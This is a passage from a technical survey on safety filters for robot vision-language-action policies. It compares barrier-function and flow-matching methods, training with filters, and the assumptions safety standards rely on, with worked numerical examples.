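The paper proves that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the two ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Discarding the farthest 20% of the points can leave part of the obstacle outside its ellipsoid. Suppose the obstacle is a frying pan 20 cm across, with a handle 15 cm long and 2 cm wide. If the depth points are spread evenly over the pan, about 9% of them are on the handle, and nearly all of these are among the farthest 20%. The ellipsoid can then leave most of the handle uncovered, and the gripper could hit it while $h$ is still positive. The cameras may also miss the far side of an object, which could leave that side outside the ellipsoid.

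The theorem doesn't apply to the forearm, a second obstacle or an object in the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified or badly located obstacles, to the discarded points and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. Misidentification is probably not the main cause, because when Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran AEGIS with the correct obstacle labels from the simulator, the robot still collided in 27% of runs.

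### Finding the target in the model's attention

AEGIS chooses its obstacle only once, so its information becomes outdated if objects move. KNOWS, a filter from *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is about to touch, and it updates this choice at every step.

KNOWS identifies the target using one of the VLA model's attention heads, parts of the network that give each patch of the image a weight. From four test runs, the team chose the head that put the most weight on the object the arm was reaching for or, once the arm was holding something, on the destination. They used this head in all their experiments. KNOWS adds up the weight on each object over several recent steps and divides it by the object's area in the image. If a bowl covers 4 patches and receives 30% of the weight, while a cabinet covers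 40 patches and receives 50%, the bowl has 7.5% per patch and the cabinet 1.25%, so KNOWS selects the bowl as the target. If the two highest values are too close, KNOWS protects every object until the target becomes clear.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds and replaces the vision-language model that names the obstacle, but KNOWS still needs a separate network to outline the objects in each image. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 actions a second.

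The barrier for each obstacle is

$$h = n \cdot (c_R - c_O) - w_R(n) - w_O(n)$$

where $c_R$ and $c_O$ are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, $n$ is a direction from the obstacle towards the gripper, and $w_R$ and $w_O$ are the ellipsoids' half-widths in that direction. If the centres are 30 cm apart along $n$ and the half-widths are 12 and 10 cm, the gap is 8 cm. Park and colleagues call $h$ a practical margin instead of a formal certificate. In fact, a positive $h$ for any direction is enough to prove that the ellipsoids don't overlap. The weaker points are that the quadratic program uses a linear approximation of $h$, and that each obstacle's ellipsoid keeps the shape it had at the start.

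The team added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the run. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in 76% of these runs without a filter. A filter that received the exact obstacle at the start but never updated it reduced this only to 71%, while KNOWS reduced it to 27%. With stationary obstacles, the filter that never updated did better, with collisions in 21% of runs compared with 27% for KNOWS. KNOWS did worst on long tasks, colliding in 40% to 46% of runs with stationary obstacles. It protects only the gripper, so the elbow and upper arm can still hit things.

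### Protecting the whole arm and the object it holds

Wilkinson and colleagues cover the rest of the arm with VLPSA. Instead of fitting an ellipsoid to each obstacle, their software divides the space around the robot into small cells and marks those that contain something. It then computes a barrier function for all the free space at once by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ in free space, with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{ on every obstacle surface}$$

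The solution is smooth and positive everywhere in free space. In one dimension, between two walls 0.4 m apart and with $f = -2$, it is $h = x(0.4 - x)$, which is zero at both walls and 0.04 in the middle.

The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm's surface. It spaces the points so that every part of the surface is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a point, and enlarges all obstacles by $\varepsilon$. If the points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays outside the real ones. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds points around the held object. It also removes the target and the destination from the map so that the robot can touch them.

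Smaller cells make the map more precise but slower to compute. A uniform grid of 1 cm cells took 262 milliseconds per update. Combining a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace with a 1 cm grid around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Without the extra points for held objects, the share was 76.7%. With VLPSA, the robot completed 55.5% of tasks, compared with 49.1% without a filter and 68.1% with AEGIS in the same tests. It completed about the same share of tasks without any collision under both filters, 52.1% with VLPSA and 54.4% with AEGIS. Many of the failures with VLPSA happened because the policy reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

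The team attributes the remaining collisions to obstacles that never appeared in the camera images, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the invisible shapes the simulator uses to calculate contact, which can be larger than the visible objects. On a real Franka FR3 arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras, the filter ran 150 times a second. In one long trial, the arm placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and $h$ stayed positive throughout.

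### Following a moving hazard

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS and requires less hardware. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the quadratic program. The software fits an ellipsoid to the hazard once, then tracks a group of pixels on the hazard from image to image and shifts the ellipsoid's centre by the same amount. This assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and doesn't turn much.

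Agarwal and Raghunathan tested six conditions, five of them with hazards that moved at 5 cm/s. Averaged over all six, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. Part of the improvement came from covering the wrist and forearm, which reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2% with stationary hazards.

To separate the causes of the remaining collisions, the team examined runs in which the hazard moved 30 cm in one direction. The collision rate was 30.3% when the ellipsoid stayed in its original place, 22.4% with image tracking, and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. Better perception would therefore have prevented only a small part of the remaining collisions.

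One reason is that the barrier condition leaves out the hazard's speed. When the ellipsoids touch, the condition only requires the arm not to move closer, so a hazard can still move into a stationary arm. Once they overlap, the arm has to retreat at ten times the overlap per second, so it doesn't match the speed of a hazard approaching at 5 cm/s until the overlap reaches 5 mm. Also, if the quadratic program has no solution, the software executes the policy's original action. KNOWS stops the arm instead, which is the safer default near a stationary obstacle.

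A real SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The result with the filter is compatible with a true contact rate of anywhere from 4% to 46%. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

### Constraints inside flow matching

AEGIS corrects each action without taking into account the actions that follow, although the policy has already generated them. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use the whole chunk. $\pi_{0.5}$ turns random noise into a chunk in ten steps. After each step, their method adds up the velocities in the current chunk to predict the gripper's path. It then computes the clearance $B_j$ at each point $j$, minus a 1 cm margin, and finds the smallest change $\delta$ to the chunk that satisfies

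$$B_j \ge 0.1\,B_{j-1} \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, 10$$

The network continues from the corrected chunk, so its later steps can adapt to the change.

Suppose the ten actions would each move the gripper 1 cm straight towards an obstacle, and the safe region ends after 8 cm. AEGIS would leave the first seven actions unchanged and shorten the last three so that each halves the remaining distance to the edge of the safe region. If the only requirement is that the gripper stays in the safe region, the smallest correction to the whole chunk shortens every action by 2 mm. In two or three dimensions, correcting the whole chunk at once lets the gripper start to curve round an obstacle early.

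On SafeLIBERO without rotation, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The difference was largest for long tasks, where it completed 76.8% and AEGIS completed 43.8%. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to find them with cameras. Their robot may also have had more time, because its runs averaged as many as 484 steps on some tasks where AEGIS had a limit of 300.

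The method protects only the gripper. It also approximates the distance between the gripper and the obstacle, and English and colleagues suspect that this approximation leaves too little clearance for some shapes. In one scenario, the method avoided collisions in 46% of runs, compared with 78% for AEGIS.

Early in the process, a chunk is mostly noise, so a correction may be made for a predicted collision that would never happen. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) therefore uses a constraint that starts loose and tightens until it matches the safe set at the end. *SafeFlowMatcher* corrects a path only after the network has generated all of it. Like the earlier *Safe Flow Matching* (2025), it generates paths for motion planning and isn't a general VLA model.

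*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* combines several constraints into one smooth function. The usual formula for this is

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln \sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

which is never larger than the smallest of the individual barriers $h_i$, so a positive $h$ means that all of them are positive. The price is some extra caution. With five obstacles and $\kappa = 100$ per metre, $h$ can be up to 1.6 cm too low.

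### Filtering after sampling or during it

The table shows each system's results on SafeLIBERO with stationary obstacles, without and with the filter. The tests used different controllers, time limits and definitions of a collision, so the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows.

| System | Protected parts | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
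| AEGIS, no rotation | Gripper | 81% → 22% | 51% → 68% |
| KNOWS | Gripper | 82% → 27% | 56% → 69% |
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 83% → 27% | 60% → 60% |
| Constrained flow matching | Gripper | 81% → 17% | 51% → 82% |

A filter that acts after sampling offers a stronger guarantee than a constraint inside the sampler, because it can check each action against the latest measurements just before the robot executes it. A constraint inside the sampler applies to a predicted path, and if the robot then executes the whole chunk, an obstacle can move for half a second before the next check. English and colleagues apply their last correction after the network's last step, so the network cannot undo it, and the finished chunk satisfies the constraints if the optimisation succeeds.

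Both approaches are fast enough. AEGIS takes about 4 milliseconds for ten actions, and ten corrections inside the sampler take up to 10 milliseconds. By comparison, Agarwal and Raghunathan measured 343 milliseconds on a laptop for a single call of $\pi_{0.5}$ in its standard configuration. The practical difference is that a constraint inside flow matching requires control over the sampling software, while a filter that acts afterwards works with any model that outputs gripper velocities.

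Both also change the policy's distribution over actions. Suppose the policy's choice of sideways position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and only positions at least 1 cm to the right of the mean are safe. About 84% of draws are then unsafe, and a filter that makes the smallest possible correction moves all of them to exactly 1 cm. Redrawing until a position is safe would preserve the relative probabilities of the safe positions, which average 1.5 cm, but would take about six draws.

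Correcting an action chunk during sampling lets the network move it back towards familiar motions, but the resulting chunks still don't follow the policy's own distribution restricted to safe actions. *BayesFP* (2026) points out that the common method of adding a collision penalty to each sampling step has no principled correction for this mismatch.

### Training the policy to avoid collisions

Developers can also build safety into the policy itself. SafeVLA, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses constrained reinforcement learning, which rewards the robot for completing tasks while limiting the average penalty for unsafe events. This requires expensive retraining, and Hu and colleagues object that it treats safety as a soft goal, so the finished policy may still act unsafely. Kim and colleagues found limited evidence for methods that build safety into how the policy generates its actions.

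A simpler option is to train on safe examples. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. To make the demonstrations, people marked a few key positions and a motion planner computed the paths between them. The paper then tested the models on 60 simulated tasks that involved grasping objects safely, working with people and avoiding obstacles. Any safety violation ended the run and counted as a failure.

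$\pi_{0.5}$ did best overall. It completed 58% of runs with familiar stationary obstacles on the table and 57% with unfamiliar ones. When the obstacle was a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, it completed 51%. In grasping tasks, its success rate fell from 79% to 35% when the objects lay at unusual angles. The original OpenVLA completed at most 22% of runs in any category.

In most failures, the arm hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward position or picked up the wrong object. With familiar obstacles on the table, $\pi_{0.5}$ had a collision in 2.7% of runs, or 6.3% when the objects were in new places. A motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene completed 87% of the runs with unfamiliar hand-held objects and had no collisions.

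$\pi_{0.5}$'s collision rate in these runs was 12.7% with 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% with 500. Each figure comes from about 150 runs, so the difference is roughly four collisions and could easily be chance.

In another 15 tasks, the team tested whether two other models would refuse dangerous instructions. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those in which the danger depended on the context. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively. A collision filter would not stop a robot from carrying out a dangerous instruction if the arm kept clear of every obstacle.

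## How a safety filter changes the policy's task performance

Policies that learn from demonstrations are sensitive to a safety filter's corrections, because a corrected action can take the robot to a state absent from the demonstrations.

Suppose a policy learned to move a cup to a shelf from demonstrations that all followed a straight line, and the filter moves the arm 10 cm to the side to avoid someone's elbow. The training data doesn't include that position, so the policy's next proposed actions are less reliable. Some are unsafe, and when the filter corrects them, the arm may end up even further from the demonstrated path.

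Some invented numbers show how this feedback adds up. Say the filter corrects 2% of proposals in familiar states and 20% in unfamiliar ones. Each correction in a familiar state takes the robot to an unfamiliar one, and from there it has a 10% chance per step of getting back. In the long run, the robot spends $0.02/(0.02+0.1) = 1/6$ of its time in unfamiliar states. The filter then corrects

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 2\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 20\% = 5\%$$

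of all proposals, 2.5 times as many as in familiar states alone.

A safety filter can reduce task performance only slightly if its corrections are gentle. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for a real robot hand that turns and shifts objects between its fingers. The filter adds a learned correction to each action, and a single setting controls how cautious it is. It reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of target positions reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%.

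### Braking along the planned path

PACS, Römer and colleagues' filter for diffusion policies, changes how fast the arm moves but not the path it follows. It adds up the joint movements in an action chunk to get a series of waypoints, then computes the fastest trajectory through all of them that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It uses reachable sets to check, a thousand times a second, that the arm could still stop safely after the next short piece of this trajectory. If the check fails, the arm brakes and waits without leaving the path.

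The policy's inputs during braking must also resemble its training data, so on the real arm the policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds.

The team tested PACS on three simulated tasks while a ball moved around the table in fixed patterns. The results table shows the number of successful runs out of 100 for each task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
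| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectory without braking ("OFF") | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| PACS, stopping before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, limiting contact energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| One action at a time, stopping before contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| One action at a time, limiting contact energy | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

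Braking does not explain the drop from 91% to about 70%, because the drop also appears in the OFF row, where the software computes the same trajectory but never brakes. The original controller steers the gripper directly, whereas all the other versions first convert the policy's gripper movements into joint movements. Römer and colleagues think that small errors in this conversion explain most of the loss. The conversion may not be the only cause, because the original controller also executed eight actions of 50 milliseconds each before starting a new chunk, while PACS executed two of 100 milliseconds each.

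Braking itself changed the average from 70% to 69% or 72%. With 300 runs per row, a difference of up to about six percentage points could be due to chance, so the experiment can't rule out a small drop.

Using the whole chunk made a large difference. Earlier filters of this kind accept only one goal position at a time and plan for the arm to stop there. The arm then either stops at every waypoint, which is very slow, or skips some and loses precision.

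### Working next to people

Römer and colleagues also tested PACS on a real Franka arm with three tasks, each learned from 50 demonstrations. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and it had to stop before any contact. In the handover task, it took a block from a moving hand and had to limit its contact energy to 0.265 joules, or 0.014 joules if it could clamp the hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth and had to keep its contact energy within 0.001 joules. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

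The experiments used a diffusion policy on all three tasks and a small VLA model, SmolVLA, on the handover. The robot completed 96 of 120 runs with PACS and 95 of 120 without it. It never broke the safety rules with PACS, but without it, the robot broke them in every run, for 56% of the time on average. A violation meant that the arm was moving too fast when contact was possible, so most violations need not have involved an impact.

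Computing a new trajectory for each chunk also made the robot faster. With nobody nearby, the sorting task took 21.7 seconds instead of 25.2, and the success rate was the same, at 93%.

### Was the barrier function a fair opponent?

The barrier filter's 4% in simulation should be compared with 70%, because both results used the same conversion to joint movements, but the loss is still very large. In the sorting task on the real arm, the robot succeeded in 43% of runs with the barrier filter and 80% with PACS. Recorded paths show that the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy then had difficulty recovering.

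But the two filters did different jobs. Under the rule for the sorting task, a person may touch the arm once it has stopped, so PACS can wait. The barrier filter also moves the arm away from an approaching hand. The team compared PACS with only one barrier design, and barrier filters behave very differently depending on the barrier and its constants.

Task performance hardly dropped in other experiments. When Agarwal and Raghunathan tested $\pi_{0.5}$ around moving hazards, it completed 62.9% of tasks without a filter, 61.4% with their own barrier filter and 65.2% with OSCBF, another barrier filter. Their hazards moved slowly and had nothing to do with the task, so a short detour was often enough. A hand that reaches for blocks on the same table is much harder to avoid. We can therefore infer little about barrier filters in general from the 4%, but the sorting result is still good evidence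 that swerving around people can disrupt a policy trained only on direct movements.

### Teaching the policy more than one route

PACS can't help if an obstacle stays on the planned path, because the arm stops and waits indefinitely. The robot has to go around the obstacle, and its policy has to know how to continue from there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with InteR-VLA, a method for collecting more varied demonstrations.

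The experiments used a real Franka arm, a barrier filter based on AEGIS, and two VLA models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5. The robot had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every test. Each model learned from 50 direct demonstrations and 150 additional ones, which were more direct movements, curved and sideways movements without an obstacle in the way, or detours above and to either side of an obstacle. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task.

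| Additional demonstrations | Sponge, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 30% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| Direct, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none of the 240 runs with it. But with the filter on, $\pi_{0.5}$ almost never finished its task if it had learned only direct movements. Varied demonstrations solved most of this problem, even though they contained no obstacle to avoid. Each success rate comes from 20 runs, so a measured 65% is compatible with a true rate between 41% and 85%. The gap between 5% and 65% is still too large to be chance.

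Both types of varied demonstrations also outperformed direct ones by at least 20 percentage points in every test with obstacles of new sizes, types and locations. When the team reduced the additional sponge demonstrations from 150 to 50, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed 60% of runs after training with detours and 50% after training with varied movements. In another test, the team trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 100 detours from the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of closing the drawer. It completed 65% of drawer runs, compared with 5% when all the demonstrations were direct. If this holds more widely, developers won't have to record detours for every new task.

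The paper supports the method with a short proof. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the new ones and $p_S$ the distribution the robot encounters with the filter. If the new demonstrations make up a share $\beta$ of the data, the distance between the combined data $p_D$ and $p_S$ satisfies

$$\text{TV}(p_D, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\text{TV}(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,\text{TV}(p_\nu, p_S)$$

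where TV adds up the differences between two distributions over all states and, as the paper defines it, runs from 0 to 2. For example, if the direct demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from $p_S$ and the new ones at 0.8, data with $\beta = 0.75$ is at a distance of at most 1.0.

The proof assumes that the new demonstrations are closer to $p_S$, which is the claim in question, and nobody can measure $p_S$ while collecting the demonstrations. It also treats $p_S$ as fixed, although $p_S$ changes when the policy does. The support for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

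### Reinforcement learning with the filter in place

A policy that learns by trial and error can adapt to the filter during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter does not necessarily limit how good such a policy can become. Many researchers have believed that it does, because it prevents the robot from trying some actions.

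Suppose a robot near a wall could earn 10 points by accelerating, 6 by coasting and 1 by braking, but accelerating is unsafe. A policy trained without a filter always proposes to accelerate. If the filter replaces this with braking, the robot earns 1 point, even though it could have coasted for 6. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *FAITH* that the smallest change to an action isn't always the best one for the task. A policy trained with the filter receives only 1 point when it proposes to accelerate, so it learns to coast.

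The theorem extends this to whole sequences of actions. It requires a perfect filter $\phi$, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if all the states it can lead to are in the largest possible safe set. The theorem then makes three claims:

- The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter.
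- If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in training with the filter, then together with the same filter it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward that any safe policy can earn.

The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. The policy may propose any action, but only safe ones reach the motors, and every safe action remains available. The best choice in each state $s$ therefore has the same value either way:

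$$\max_{a}\Bigl\{r\bigl(s,\phi(s,a)\bigr) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr]\Bigr\} = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Bigl\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. On the left, $s'$ is the state reached by taking the filtered action. The two problems have the same value equation, so they have the same solution.

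The theorem has demanding conditions: training must start in the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and neither the surroundings nor the filter may change over time. If the filter is too cautious and also blocks coasting, the robot can't earn more than 1 point, however long it trains. The theorem uses the best safe policy as its benchmark, so it doesn't guarantee the 10 points that an unsafe policy could earn. It also covers only the result of successful training and doesn't specify how long that training takes.

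Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car that had to drive to a goal or circle quickly inside a square. They used two filters with a learned fallback. One relied on a learned value function. The other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps before each action and allowed the action only if the car would come to a stop safely. With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in any of the five training runs on each task. The value-function filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with the two unfiltered methods used for comparison. Final rewards with the filters matched or exceeded those of the other methods. The simulating filter used an exact copy of the car's simulated environment, an advantage that a real robot doesn't have.

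Later experiments suggest that the benefits of training through a filter remain when the filter is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints through a learned filter. The policy had a safety rate of 99.95% while walking and keeping clear of a protected region, and it earned 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. The reward dropped when they didn't train the policy through the filter.

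Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found the same in a game where one four-legged robot tries to get past another. Robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of simulated games and played safely, without falling, colliding or leaving the field, in 87.9%. The best robots trained without it won 68.1%. Adding the filter to these robots after training cut their win rate to 46.0% and left their safety rate at about 69%. They kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupted their tactics.

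### Removing the filter after training

Some developers want to train a policy with a filter and then deploy it without one, for example because the robot's computer is too slow or its sensors are too noisy for the filter. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the policy may have come to depend on the filter.

One cause is what *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. Suppose a barrier filter limits a robot's speed to 0.6 m/s when it is 0.3 m from a wall. Proposals of 0.7 and 1.0 m/s both become 0.6 m/s and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer the slower one. Without the filter, the policy may drive the robot at 1.0 m/s.

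In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how a safety filter affected the task performance of a simulated robot that had to reach a goal between obstacles. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
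| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse without the filter than a policy that had never had one. The penalty largely prevents this because it grows with the size of the correction. With a barrier constant of 2 per second, the penalty before weighting is 0.14 points for a proposal of 0.7 m/s in the example above and 0.87 for one of 1.0 m/s. Most of the success without a filter comes from the penalty, since the policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as the one trained with both. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped training up. A humanoid trained with both methods avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

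A penalty isn't always enough. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that it fell short in the Snake experiments because the shield intervened too early for the policy to learn the link between the blocked action and the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes switching the shield off gradually, by applying it with a certain probability, so that the policy can learn from some of the consequences of its own choices. This makes sense only if those consequences are harmless or simulated.

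A policy that does well without its filter still lacks the filter's guarantee, as *HULK* (2026) acknowledges about a humanoid trained this way. The same is true of policies trained on varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter in the sponge task, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided the obstacle in 80% of runs after training on varied demonstrations and 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

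### Braking, swerving or retraining

Braking suits an arm that works next to people, because a person who blocks its path will usually move away. If a box blocks the path instead, the arm will never finish its task. Braking works with an existing policy if the policy doesn't depend on how fast the arm moves and the arm can safely stand still.

The robot then has to swerve, so developers should record demonstrations away from the direct route before adding the filter. The robot could also brake first and go around only if the path is still blocked after a few seconds. This would keep detours rare, but the filter would need to plan new routes, which Römer and colleagues leave to future work.

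Retraining the policy with the filter in place is the most thorough solution when there is a good simulator and a clear reward, as there often are for walking and driving. It is much harder for a task such as feeding someone, because the simulator would have to reproduce the food, the fork and the person's reactions.

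## What the guarantees assume, and what safety standards require

A safety filter protects people only while its assumptions hold. The proofs assume that the robot knows where obstacles are and how its own body responds, that the computer finishes in time, that the rule being enforced covers the relevant harms, and that a safe fallback exists. Each assumption can fail on a real robot, and industrial safety standards address several of them by means other than proof.

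### Obstacles seen within a known error

A barrier filter calculates with an estimated state $\hat x$, which may differ from the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a condition that keeps the robot safe if the error never exceeds a known bound $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla h(\hat x) \cdot \bigl(f(\hat x) + g(\hat x)u\bigr) - \epsilon\,\bigl(L_1 + L_2\|u\|\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x))$$

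Here $L_1$ is the sum of the fastest rates at which $\nabla h \cdot f$ and $\alpha(h)$ can change with the state, and $L_2$ is the fastest rate at which $\nabla h \cdot g$ can change. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary barrier condition.

Suppose a robot drives straight at an obstacle 0.3 m away, with $\alpha = 2$ per second. Then $L_1$ is 2 and $L_2$ is 0. If the measured distance could be wrong by 5 cm, the speed limit falls from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s, just as if the filter had subtracted 5 cm from the distance.

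The $L_2$ term matters when the robot can also misjudge the obstacle's direction. Near a round pillar 1 m across, $L_2$ is 2 per metre. A robot moving past this pillar at 1 m/s, again 0.3 m from its surface and with a 5 cm error, is allowed to approach the surface at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the error could reach 0.5 m, no command would satisfy the condition within 0.5 m of the pillar.

Engineers can also use the condition to work out how accurate the cameras need to be. If the robot in the first example must be able to approach at 0.4 m/s, their error can't exceed 10 cm.

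Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway. Their proof assumes that each measurement identifies exactly one state. This assumption fails when a pallet hides a person, because the camera image is the same whether or not someone is behind the pallet. A bound on the error for visible objects doesn't cover this case.

A cautious robot therefore has to allow for someone stepping out of any hidden area. The warehouse robot takes one second and 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, so the robot has to start braking at least 2.55 m from the corner of the pallet. If it slows to 0.4 m/s beforehand, 1.15 m is enough.

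More checks don't help if they all rely on the same wrong information. In an example by Or, an outdated map shows a clear aisle, and the policy proposes a shortcut through it. The low-level controller accepts the command because it uses the same map.

### A body and a computer that perform as modelled

A heavy load can make the model of the robot's brakes inaccurate. Suppose a 60 kg robot needs a force of 120 N to brake at 2 m/s². With a 40 kg load and the same force, it brakes at only 1.2 m/s², and its stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 25 to 42 cm. Engineers can design the filter for the heaviest permitted load, but an empty robot will then be slower than necessary. The robot can instead weigh each load and adjust its limits. It can also compare its actual braking with the model's prediction and slow down if the brakes are getting weaker.

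Safety engineers call the conditions a system is built for its operational design domain. Hess and colleagues explain that standards for automated vehicles require the vehicle to detect when it is about to leave this domain and to start a controlled fallback. Similarly, if a robot's guarantee assumes a dry floor, the robot needs a way to recognise a wet one.

A filter's average computing time isn't enough to show that it will meet its deadlines. Suppose a filter usually takes 8 milliseconds but exceeds its 50-millisecond limit once in 100,000 steps. At 20 steps a second, this happens about every 83 minutes. If the computer then freezes for half a second while the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the robot travels 50 cm on an outdated command. A verified backup stop solves this problem only if a device other than the frozen computer can start it. Industrial controllers use a watchdog, a separate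 timer that triggers a stop when the computer fails to send its regular signal.

### Harm that the rule leaves out

A robot can obey its rule and still hurt someone. For example, an arm that always stays 30 cm away from people can still pour hot coffee into someone's lap. Hess and colleagues note that a filter doesn't identify hazards or show that a list of hazards is complete. Engineers have to do this in a hazard analysis before they design the filter.

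The survey breaks down the rate of severe harm into four factors:

$$R_{\text{harm}} = R_{HB} \cdot P_{E|HB} \cdot P_{C|E} \cdot P_{S|C}$$

$R_{HB}$ is how often the robot behaves hazardously, and $P_{E|HB}$ is the probability that this leads to a critical event, such as an arm swinging towards a person. $P_{C|E}$ is the probability that the system can't control the event, and $P_{S|C}$ is the probability that severe harm follows.

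Suppose a robot behaves hazardously once an hour and the three probabilities are 10%, 50% and 10%. Severe harm then occurs once in 200 hours on average. A perfect collision filter would reduce $P_{C|E}$ to zero, but only for collisions. If 1% of the hazardous behaviours are spills with the same probabilities, severe harm still occurs once in 20,000 hours, or about every 2.3 years of continuous operation. Putting a lid on the cup can reduce this remaining rate, which the collision filter doesn't affect.

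Hess and colleagues also describe a $P_{C|E}$ of zero as an idealisation, because engineers never know the disturbances and measurement errors exactly.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

Most of the filters tested on robot arms can stop the arm as a fallback. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it collapse. Suppose it weighs 70 kg and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 m to 0.1 m above the floor. The fall releases about 550 joules, more than a thousand times the 0.49 joules that the arm in an earlier example could safely transfer to a hand in a blunt contact. Only part of this energy would reach a person, but a robot 1.7 m tall could hit anyone within about 1.7 m of its feet.

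Freezing the joints doesn't stop a walking robot safely either. A standard model treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height $z$ above a foot at position $p$. The mass accelerates away from the foot:

$$\ddot x = \omega^2 (x - p), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z}$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In this model, the robot comes to rest over its foot only if it places the foot at the capture point,

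$$p = x + \frac{\dot x}{\omega}$$

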